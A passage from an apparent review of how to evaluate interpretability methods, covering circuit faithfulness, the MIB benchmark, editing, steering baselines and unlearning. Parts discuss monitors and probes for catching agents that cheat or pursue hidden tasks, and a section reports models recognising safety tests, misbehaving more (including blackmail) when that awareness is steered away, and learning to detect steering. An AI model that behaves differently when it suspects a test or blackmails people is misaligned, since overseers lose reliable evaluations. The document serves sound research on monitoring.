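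Wilhelm and colleagues describe the signal as earlier than checks on the output, but their accuracy figures don't test this. Those figures come from answers without written reasoning, where the monitor averages its score over the whole answer and so decides only at the end. A high score at the first few tokens could also mean that the classifier recognizes which kind of fine-tuning the model had, whether or not the model is about to cheat in this answer. The researchers used GPT-4o's verdicts on finished answers as ground truth and did not test a judge on partial text.

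Even a study with good timing data can score early warnings as errors. Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose lie-detection probes beat text monitors on AI agents, recorded the step at which each agent began its hidden task. They counted all earlier steps as harmless, so a probe that flagged the two steps before the task began would have produced two false positives. That is reasonable for measuring detection, but to measure early warning, they could set each threshold on honest runs alone and record when the probe and the text monitor first cross their thresholds in the other runs. In the example they plot, the probe's score crosses the threshold just as the hidden task begins, so its lead time is zero.

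## Testing localization

Developers who know a model has a fault may want to find the part that causes it. Suppose the bank's chatbot sometimes adds two amounts incorrectly, and an engineer claims to have localized the problem. The engineer could mean any of three things.

| Claim | Test | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| These components do the addition | Disable everything else and see whether the model can still add | Random components of the same number and type |
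| This direction represents the carried one | Swap in its value from another sum and check the predicted change | The same swap with the whole activation, or with its individual numbers |
| This is the best place to edit | Edit there and measure how well it works | The same kind of edit at a default layer and at random places |

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, the chatbot may do addition in its middle layers, but editing an earlier layer may correct the mistakes just as well.

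### Faithfulness

A language model's main components are attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Researchers call the connections between these components edges. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they ablate everything outside it, meaning that they replace those activations with uninformative values, and record m, the model's preference for the right answer over a particular wrong one. (More precisely, m is the difference between the two answers' logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities.) Faithfulness is

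f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, the circuit's faithfulness is

(3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.80.

If a random circuit of the same size scores 1.2, its faithfulness is 0.20, so the engineer's circuit does much better.

The random circuit should also have the same mix of components as the circuit being tested. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that MLP blocks are about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. Components chosen purely at random would be almost all attention heads, which are much smaller than MLP blocks, so the baseline would be too weak.

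Faithfulness can exceed 1, which means the circuit does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that push the model away from the right answer. Such a circuit might score 4.7, which gives a faithfulness of 1.2. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports a median faithfulness well over 100% in one test of the best-known circuit for the sentence about Mary and John.

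### What replaces the ablated activations

Researchers can ablate activations by setting them to zero, to their average over many prompts, or to their values on another prompt (resampling). Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose a country's capital from two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 neurons, which are single numbers inside the MLP blocks. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But resampling the selected neurons, which means replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals, had almost no effect either, because the values hardly change from one question to the next. The model needs these neurons to have roughly their usual values,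 but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital. Comparing them with random neurons would not have revealed this, so Yavuz recommends resampling as a second control.

Resampling can also make a circuit look worse. Activations from another prompt may contain misleading information, such as a different name, and averaging over prompts mostly removes this information. For the Mary and John circuit, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found lower faithfulness with resampling than with averaging. The result also changed when the researchers ablated edges instead of whole components, and when they averaged over more prompts.

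The replacement prompt affects what task the circuit has to do. Mueller and colleagues point out that if this prompt has a random name in place of Mary, the circuit only has to prefer Mary to that name. Their benchmark, MIB, therefore fixes the replacement prompt for every example. Someone comparing two circuits should likewise use the same ablation for both.

### Circuit size

A circuit that contains the whole model has a faithfulness of exactly 1, so comparing circuits of different sizes is misleading. MIB instead measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and calculates two areas:

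CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

where k runs from 0 to 1 and C_k is the circuit that a method proposes when it may use a share k of the edges. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher values are better for someone looking for components that help with the task. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower values are better for someone who wants to explain what the model actually does.

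Suppose random edges reproduce none of the model's behavior until the circuit contains the whole model. Faithfulness is then 0 at every measured size up to 50% and 1 at 100%. MIB connects these points with straight lines, so CPR is 0.25 and CMD is 0.75. The random circuits in MIB had CMD scores of 0.68 to 0.75, close to this worst case.

The areas have a drawback similar to AUROC's. Circuits with at most 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of the curve's width, although people usually want to study small circuits. Researchers should therefore report the curve as well as the area.

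### What MIB found about circuits

MIB has one track for circuits and one for variables. Its main models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks use sentences like the one about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object mentioned in the prompt, and school science questions. The variable track adds questions about cities. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

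EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters, was the best circuit method on average. Its CMD scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, far better than those of random circuits.

Patching each edge to measure its effect exactly did not always work better. On the Mary and John task, it gave a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because the exact method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many.

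They also trained a model with a known circuit to check whether the methods find the right edges. EAP-IG ranked a true edge above a false one 71% of the time, while a variant that scored slightly lower on average elsewhere did so 81% of the time. So the methods that rank highest on faithfulness may not be the best at finding the true circuit.

### Interchange interventions

To test whether a direction represents a variable, researchers first write down the algorithm they think the model uses. For 17 + 25, the algorithm might add 7 and 5, write down 2, carry the one, and then add the tens to get 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is zero. Replacing the carry in the first sum with the zero from the second would make the algorithm output 32.

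In an interchange intervention, researchers make the same swap inside the model. They run the model on 30 + 47 and record the value along the direction that supposedly represents the carried one. They then run it on 17 + 25 with the recorded value in place of the original. An answer of 32 supports the claim. An answer of 42 means the swap had no effect, and 77 means it transferred the whole answer instead of one variable. The score is the percentage of such pairs for which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

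Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing what to swap in an activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions specifically for the variable. Three other methods learn which ready-made parts to swap: the activation's individual numbers, its main directions of variation, or SAE latents. The simplest baseline swaps the entire activation. The table gives the average score across layers for three of the variables, with the best layer in parentheses.

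| What the researchers swap | Position of the right option, Gemma-2 | Carried one, Llama-3.1 | Country of a city, Gemma-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 (93) | 54 (65) | 57 (67) |
| Individual numbers | 63 (84) | 47 (58) | 53 (65) |
| Main directions of variation | 52 (81) | 37 (56) | 47 (53) |
| SAE latents | 51 (65) | 38 (55) | 49 (56) |
| Entire activation | 44 (77) | 35 (45) | 49 (57) |

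DAS has an advantage because it can construct new directions for each variable. Comparing SAEs with individual numbers is fairer, since the same procedure selects the parts in both cases. SAE latents had a lower average than individual numbers in all 16 comparisons, although sometimes by only one point. This is a poor result for SAEs, but it applies only to known variables and to the public SAEs that MIB used.

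A low score can also mean that the proposed algorithm is wrong. Results for the carried one were at chance for Gemma-2 and only slightly promising for Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest these models may not carry the one, or may represent it in a way the tested methods cannot find.

### The shared task and later results

In 2025, the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to improve on MIB's baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most successful circuit entries combined several methods or removed unreliable edges.

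*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes an entry that averages the scores different methods give each edge. Its best version raised CPR for GPT-2 on the Mary and John task from 1.85 with EAP-IG to 2.43. Another team recalculated the scores on resampled data and discarded edges that sometimes seemed to help and sometimes to hurt. Its CMD scores were close to those of the best baselines on most tasks, but much worse for Llama on multiple-choice questions (0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG). The teams submitted results for only some of the models and tasks, so it is hard to name a winner.

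CMD scores also have little room left to improve. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since used MIB to test gradient methods with RelP, the tool that did best in Pando, in place of ordinary gradients. On Llama-3.1, one of these methods already had an average CMD of 0.08 with ordinary gradients.

The gains were larger in the variable track. One team added non-linear steps to DAS and raised the average score for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58 to 70. However, a flexible enough method may learn to compute a variable that the model never uses, just as a flexible probe can memorize random labels. Arad and colleagues therefore call for more controls. One option would be to train the same method on a false algorithm, such as one predicting that swapping in Rome makes Paris a city in Peru. If the method also scores well on that, its success with the true countries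 is weak evidence about the model.

### Whether a circuit is unique

A model may have several circuits for a task that pass the same tests, though researchers often refer to "the circuit". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either component is 1. If researchers set B to zero, A alone still reproduces every output, so the circuit containing only A has perfect faithfulness. So does the circuit containing only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, since both are the same size.

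Intervening on single components can show which circuit is correct. When X is 1 and researchers set A to 0 in the full network, the output remains 1 because of B. The circuit with both components predicts this, but the circuit with only A predicts 0. Language models have similar backups. In GPT-2, when researchers remove the attention heads that normally supply the name in the Mary and John task, some other heads take over, so removing a component can make it look less important than it is.

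Trained networks can also have several valid explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a small network that had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It listed 56 logical formulas for this task, four of which matched the network's internal computations. In large models, the wording of the examples also affects which circuit is found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which different sentence templates for the Mary and John task led to systematically different circuits.

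Yavuz's second experiment tested how much of a circuit is necessary. It was inspired by a demonstration in which the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, which made the model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz asked three smaller models who killed the father of the film's main character, along with similar two-step questions, and copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This made the models prefer the simpler question's answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying 12 random neurons never did.

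Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its original answer was low, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after looking at some of the data. The models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger model in Goodfire's demonstration.

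Li and Subramani show why a circuit also needs to be compared with circuits for other tasks. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for six tasks in five models, then set each circuit's activations to zero. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Most of these circuits mattered more than random components, but largely because every task needs them. An engineer who compared an addition circuit only with random components could easily mistake components that every task needs for ones specific to addition.

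Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks. Circuits made of SAE latents, which Li and Subramani tested on one model, were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

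The choice of method made a large difference too. Li and Subramani used the same overlap measure as Méloux and colleagues, on which identical circuits score 1. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Researchers should therefore check whether a second method finds roughly the same circuit before calling it "the addition circuit".

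### Localization and editing

The dispute about where to edit began with ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing the weights of one MLP block. In GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6, partly because causal tracing, the patching test with the Space Needle, pointed to early and middle layers on average. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

Hase and colleagues found that, for individual facts, tracing hardly helped predict where an edit would work. Many facts appeared to be in layers far from those ROME normally edits, yet edits at the usual layers still replaced them.

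ROME may have left little for tracing to predict, since it achieved over 96% of the maximum possible change on average at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these versions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in results on average, which left more room for tracing to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the editing task used the same noisy input as tracing, but that task has little practical use.

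Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing finds where information about a fact is present as the model processes a sentence. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so an edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. On this view, tracing can correctly locate a fact even if an edit somewhere else succeeds. The study covered short factual sentences and models with up to 6 billion parameters, so tracing might be more useful for other behaviors or larger models.

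A successful edit at the predicted place isn't good evidence for localization either. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a model based on Llama-7B. Probes on these heads best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to them made the model more truthful, and doing the same to random heads worked much less well. These results looked like strong evidence that the 16 heads control truthfulness.

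Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and nearly as well as fine-tuning across all layers. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched the fine-tuned model, though none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. The selected heads' original advantage apparently came from a weak editing method that happened to suit them. A fair test of where to edit should therefore optimize the edit separately for each baseline location, since using the same method to find a direction at each one is not enough.

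### Uses for a localization result

Localization can still give rough guidance. Tracing pointed to the last token of a fact's subject, such as the final token of "Space Needle", and ROME works better there than at other tokens. In Pando, RelP was good at finding which input fields a decision depended on, though this improved predictions much less.

An engineer who wants to disable one ability without harming others has a reason to start with neurons, because Li and Subramani found that removing a task's neurons damaged that task much more than other tasks. The engineer would still need to check new examples, since the important neurons vary so much.

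The baseline for repairing the chatbot's addition is to try editing every layer. GPT-J has only 28, so an engineer working with a model of that size could optimize an edit at each one, choose the best one using validation data and test it on new sums. Localization is worth using here if it leads to an equally good edit in fewer attempts, or a better one with the same amount of work.

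## Testing causal control

An engineer can try to change a behaviour by intervening on the direction or latent that seems to cause it. Suppose the bank's chatbot agrees too readily with customers. When a customer wrongly claims that a $5 transfer is free, the chatbot confirms the claim 40% of the time. The engineer finds a direction associated with flattery and subtracts it from the chatbot's activations.

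If the 40% falls, the engineer still has several things to check. The chatbot should still agree with customers who are right, because a direction that makes it contradict everyone would also reduce the 40%. It should also still write fluently and answer other questions correctly. A random direction of the same length should have a smaller effect; otherwise, the engineer may only have disrupted the model. The bank has no reason to use steering if a sentence in the prompt or a little fine-tuning works better.

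### Comparing methods at equal damage

Stronger steering usually changes the behaviour more and does more damage. In *AxBench*, the steering benchmark from early 2025, responses followed the user's instruction less closely as the steering strength rose, whichever method the researchers used. In earlier layers, even the concept they were steering towards became rarer beyond a certain strength. The engineer should therefore test several strengths and record both effect and damage at each one. The bank's results might look like this:

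| Method | False claims confirmed | Other questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 40% | 90% |
| Weak steering | 30% | 89% |
| Medium steering | 18% | 84% |
| Strong steering | 10% | 65% |
| Short prompt | 22% | 89% |
| Prompt with examples | 12% | 87% |

Strong steering has the largest effect, but it makes the chatbot unusable. A fair comparison holds the damage constant across methods, just as a comparison of detectors fixes the false positive rate. If the bank accepts a loss of 3 percentage points on other questions, the prompt with examples reduces confirmed false claims to 12%. Steering reaches the same loss between its weak and medium settings, where linear interpolation puts confirmed false claims at about 25%. If the two methods' curves of false claims against damage crossed, the better method would depend on how much damage the bank accepts.

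The engineer should choose the steering strength and the prompt on validation questions. Testing the two methods together is also worthwhile, because steering could improve a good prompt even if steering alone does worse than the prompt.

The damage test has to cover the ways steering could mislead the people who rely on it. In AuditBench, for example, honesty steering produced false confessions, which a fluency test would not have caught.

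### Random directions and harder controls

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show that beating random directions is easier than it sounds. They steered Qwen3-14B to be less sycophantic, using a direction calculated by averaging the differences between its activations on paired examples. They then measured how far this moved the model's preference between two answers to each of 128 questions.

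Directions of equal length may not disturb a model equally, because later layers can be very sensitive to one direction and almost ignore another. Luo and colleagues therefore matched directions by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p(w) · ln(p(w) / q(w)),

where p(w) is the probability of the next token w without steering, q(w) is its probability with steering, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing, and for weak steering it roughly quadruples when the strength doubles. They adjusted the strength of every direction until the average divergence was about 0.1.

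The real direction moved the preference by 4.23 on average. The table compares it with three kinds of control direction, 320 of each. Similarity is the standard deviation of the cosine similarity to the real direction.

| Control | Similarity to the real direction | Effect that 5% of controls exceed | Controls that beat the real direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random direction | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 |
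| Random mix of the eight main directions of variation | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Same pairs, with labels swapped at random | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

Random directions are almost perpendicular to the real one, so they are easy to beat. The second control is harder to beat because it stays within the directions along which the model's activations vary most.

For the third control, Luo and colleagues flipped a coin for each pair to decide which activation to subtract from which, and averaged the differences as before. Four of the resulting directions had a larger effect than the real one. By the same formula as for random networks, the p-value is 5/321, or about 0.016, which is above the threshold of 0.01 they had fixed in advance.

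However, all four of those directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the real one. The differences within pairs lie largely along one line, so random signs often just determine which way their average points along it. A control that closely resembles the method under test is hard to beat even if the method works. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting this similarity along with the p-value, and the bank should do the same before it rejects a direction that fails such a test.

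Steering also failed on some individual questions, which the average does not show. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so steering clearly pushed the model the wrong way on at least seven questions. In tests on independent data, the shift in preference replicated for Qwen but not for a DeepSeek model, and the improvement in accuracy replicated for neither. The bank's customers see only the chatbot's answer, so a shift in preference does not help the bank unless it changes that answer.

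### How AxBench scores steering

AxBench compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from the written labels of public SAEs. Each concept has a training set of 144 examples, half of which contain the concept. The steered models must work the concept into their answers to ordinary instructions.

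GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept (c), whether it was related to the instruction (i), and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or 0 if any rating is 0. One concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", and one instruction was to explain natural selection. A prompted model compared natural selection to a master artist chiselling a sculpture. It received 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the others, which gives 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. A model steered with an SAE latent wrote up natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants. It received 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, which gives 1.2.

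The harmonic mean prevents a method from scoring well by repeating "happy" 100 times, but the average over responses can still hide large differences between methods. A method whose responses always get 1 on all three ratings has the same average score as one that alternates between perfect responses and complete failures. A novelist looking for ideas might prefer the second method, since bad drafts are easy to throw away. A bank would not want a chatbot that fails half its customers, so it needs to know the share of responses that score 0 as well as the average.

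### What AxBench found

For steering, the researchers tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, using five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to test it. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt for each concept. The researchers also tested most of the methods as detectors, on texts that included hard negatives, such as a text that uses a related word in a different sense. The table gives averages over the four layers.

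| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Bag-of-words classifier | – | 0.914 |

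LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model by training a small number of added weights. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, which the researchers introduced with the benchmark, uses labelled examples to train a direction to detect the concept and steer the model towards it at the same time.

On average, prompting scored far higher than every steering method, and its lead was larger on the bigger model. Prompting averaged 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while ReFT-r1 averaged 0.57 and 0.52. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but better models tend to follow instructions better.

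Good detection again did not guarantee good steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method, but steering with its direction hardly worked. Choosing SAE latents using labelled examples instead of the latents' own labels raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. The higher AUROC is still almost the same as the bag-of-words classifier's, which does well here partly because text written by a language model has telltale vocabulary.

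SAEs don't need labelled data, but that saves users little when they already know which concept they want. The researchers estimate that generating 144 synthetic training examples for a concept costs about $0.008.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. Language models had written the latents' labels, which often describe particular words instead of broader ideas, and some of the labels were probably wrong. If a latent labelled "baseball" responds to summer instead, steering with it will fail the baseball test however well it controls the model. On the other hand, the concepts all came from the SAEs' labels, so the benchmark included no concept that the SAEs appeared to lack.

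AxBench also has no baseline with random directions or with no steering. Even without steering, responses to some instructions will contain the concept by chance, especially a common one such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities". Prompting clearly beats SAEs either way, but without such a baseline it is hard to tell how much of the SAEs' score of 0.165 comes from steering.

### Choosing latents by their effect on output

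Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs did badly because researchers had chosen latents by what activates them instead of by what they do. Their output score measures the effect directly. They give the model the words "In my experience," turn the latent up strongly, and look at the 20 tokens its direction most favours. If the likeliest of these has rank r among all V tokens in the vocabulary and probability p, the score is approximately

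(1 − r/V) · p.

The test needs no labelled data and takes about six seconds per latent. But it favours latents that promote particular words, so it might miss one that makes a model more cautious or sarcastic without characteristic vocabulary.

They repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B and discarded latents with an output score below 0.1.

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
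| SAEs in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAEs in the repeated test, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAEs in the repeated test, with filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores in AxBench, but much of it appeared before they filtered anything. Within their own test, the filter raised the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

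Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions or because scores from an LLM judge are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged each rating over the five test responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages. Suppose one response ignores the concept (0, 2, 2) and another ignores the instruction (2, 0, 2). AxBench would score both 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2, although neither response is useful. Averaging first can never lower a score, so comparing these results with the published scores for ReFT-r1 favours SAEs.

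The filter also removes a concept from the SAE average when its latent fails, while the averages for the other methods still include all concepts. In a separate sample of latents, a much looser cut-off of 0.01 already removed about 60% of them. The results are therefore good evidence that the output score identifies latents that steer well, but they don't measure how likely an SAE is to contain such a latent for the concept a developer needs.

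*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* suggests choosing latents whose directions resemble a linear probe's. SAEs often split a concept across several latents, and the paper finds that the ones resembling the probe tend to steer about equally well. Combining them may work better than relying on the few with the highest statistical scores.

### Supervised labels

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they checked how well the share of tokens that activate the latent predicts the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches per forum.

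With these labels, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA on several forums. Random latents with their original labels did about as badly as in AxBench, so the new procedure for choosing and labelling latents probably explains the higher scores. Removing the output score from the procedure had only a modest effect, which suggests that accurate labels mattered more.

Prompting also improved with the new labels and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen think the model understood the simpler labels better. Fine-tuning might have improved for the same reason, but they did not repeat it, so they compare SAEs on easy concepts with LoRA on harder ones. Keeping the 50 best matches has the same drawback as Arad and colleagues' filter, because it selects concepts that SAEs handle well.

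Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each latent. *AxBench* reports choosing the best strength separately for each method and concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as having used one strength for all latents, so the two studies probably did not differ in this respect. They did differ in how much data they used to choose. Jørgensen and Hansen compared 20 strengths and based each choice on 15 responses, while *AxBench* compared 14 and used five. With only five responses, a poor strength can easily be chosen by luck, which would have lowered the scores of all the steering methods in *AxBench*.

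Neither study tuned prompting to a similar degree, since each concept got one prompt rather than the best of 20. An evenly tuned comparison would have GPT-4o-mini write 20 prompts per concept, choose one using the same 15 responses, and test it on the same five. This would probably increase prompting's lead. Jørgensen and Hansen also adjusted their procedure by hand on seven of the forums, though they sensibly held out four forums and one of the two layers.

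The judge also added some noise. For example, when a latent for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge gave it 0 for the concept. More importantly, the same procedure did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it, so the success on Gemma may not carry over to other models. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage and consider it more useful in research than in production.

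It may work unevenly partly because a latent affects the output differently in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from many contexts where it was active in Gemma-2-2B, and compared how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Few latents shifted these scores in one consistent direction. Latents for facts, such as which country a city is in, had more regular effects than latents for operations such as copying a word, but even the fact latents' effects usually varied along several directions.

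This makes a latent that helps with copying hard to use as a control, though it isn't really a defect, since the latent's effect should depend on the word the model copies. So engineers should test steering on many kinds of prompts, including ones unlike those they used to choose the latent.

### Steering against test awareness

Prompting performs best on AxBench because the task is to make a model mention something, and a model can be told to do that. Prompting is a much weaker baseline when the aim is to stop a model from recognizing a safety test. Telling the model "this is not a test" may well make it more likely to detect the test, since real users rarely write that.

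The best-known attempt to use steering for this is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model's internal representations of "fake or suspicious content" and of AI safety grew stronger during training, and were also active when researchers showed the model emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Anthropic steered with SAE latents and with directions from contrasting pairs, such as statements that a scenario is real or fictional. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, including the rise from 0% to roughly 8% that the Google DeepMind team cites.

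Lower test awareness may explain the rise in misbehavior, but steering might also have damaged something else, such as the model's ability to notice suspicious content. Without that ability, the model may miss signs of fraud or fail to realize that following an email's instructions would be wrong. It would then misbehave more whether or not it believed it was being tested.

The minimum control here is to steer with random directions, at a strength that disturbs ordinary text as much as the test-awareness steering does. Steering with unrelated SAE latents would be a stricter control, because the model uses those directions. If either control also raised misbehaviour to about 8%, the result would provide little evidence about test awareness.

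Another useful control is to apply the same steering to realistic conversations in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If steering only suppresses test awareness, it should have little effect there. If misbehaviour rises just as much, general damage to the model is the better explanation. Counting how often the model mentions a test isn't enough either, since steering might only stop the model from writing about a suspicion it still has.

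The strongest check uses a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and others describe a model they trained to add type hints to its Python code more often when it believes it is being tested. Steering made the model write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. Because they trained this habit deliberately, it may be easier to suppress than awareness that arose by itself.

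Alternatives to steering have problems too. Fine-tuning a model to ignore signs that it is being tested could change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Making the tests more realistic is probably the best alternative, and it avoids damaging the model, but developers cannot easily fake months of company email. A good study would compare steering with more realistic tests and with a carefully tuned prompt.

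The problem persists in Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that it mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

Models may also learn to notice steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a concept's direction to their activations. On concepts not used in training, the best model detected steering in 95.5% of cases and named the concept in 71.2%, with no false alarms on unsteered inputs. A model that noticed steering would have a new reason to think it was being tested. But these models needed training to notice it, so the result doesn't show that Claude noticed Anthropic's steering.

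### Removing knowledge

Steering can also suppress a model's knowledge, for example of how to make biological weapons. Researchers call this unlearning. In 2024, Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy tested SAEs for unlearning in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. They used two small Gemma models and multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon.

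Setting a single biology latent to a negative value made the model fail some of these questions, with little damage outside biology. Setting it to zero was not enough. An SAE never produces negative values itself, so a negative value pushes the model away from the concept instead of just deleting it. To cover more topics, the researchers had to change several latents at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of RMU, an existing unlearning method based on fine-tuning. They concluded that SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve to match fine-tuning.

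Like any other steering test, an unlearning test needs two measurements, which here are how much dangerous knowledge the model loses and how much of everything else it loses. Harmless biology matters most in the second measurement because unlearning is most likely to damage it. A useful control passes activations through the SAE without changing any latents, because the SAE's reconstruction errors alone can make a model worse. Hoang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, and Jørgensen and Hansen avoid it by adding the reconstruction error back.

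Low scores on the dangerous questions can also be misleading. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing should get about 25% right. A score of 10% would suggest that the model still has the knowledge and is avoiding the correct answers. Even if the model scores 25%, the knowledge may return when someone asks an open question, uses another language or fine-tunes the model on a few examples. Researchers should run these checks on the fine-tuning baseline too, since fine-tuning can hide knowledge without removing it.

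The right baseline depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous questions with a classifier, so SAE unlearning would have to improve on the classifier. If the company publishes the weights, users can remove the classifier, but they can just as easily leave out an SAE that has to run alongside the model. If unlearning changes the weights, as RMU does, users at least have to retrain the model to get the knowledge back.

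## Judging scientific insight

Researchers can learn something from a method even if it loses to its baselines in every comparison. Nanda and colleagues found out how their network adds, which its answers alone don't show, even though their measures of grokking may have been useless as an early warning.

Such work produces a claim about a model, and researchers can test that claim even without a score to compare. Suppose the bank's engineer browses SAE latents and comes to believe that the chatbot infers customers' wealth from how formally they write, and recommends more expensive accounts to those who write formally.

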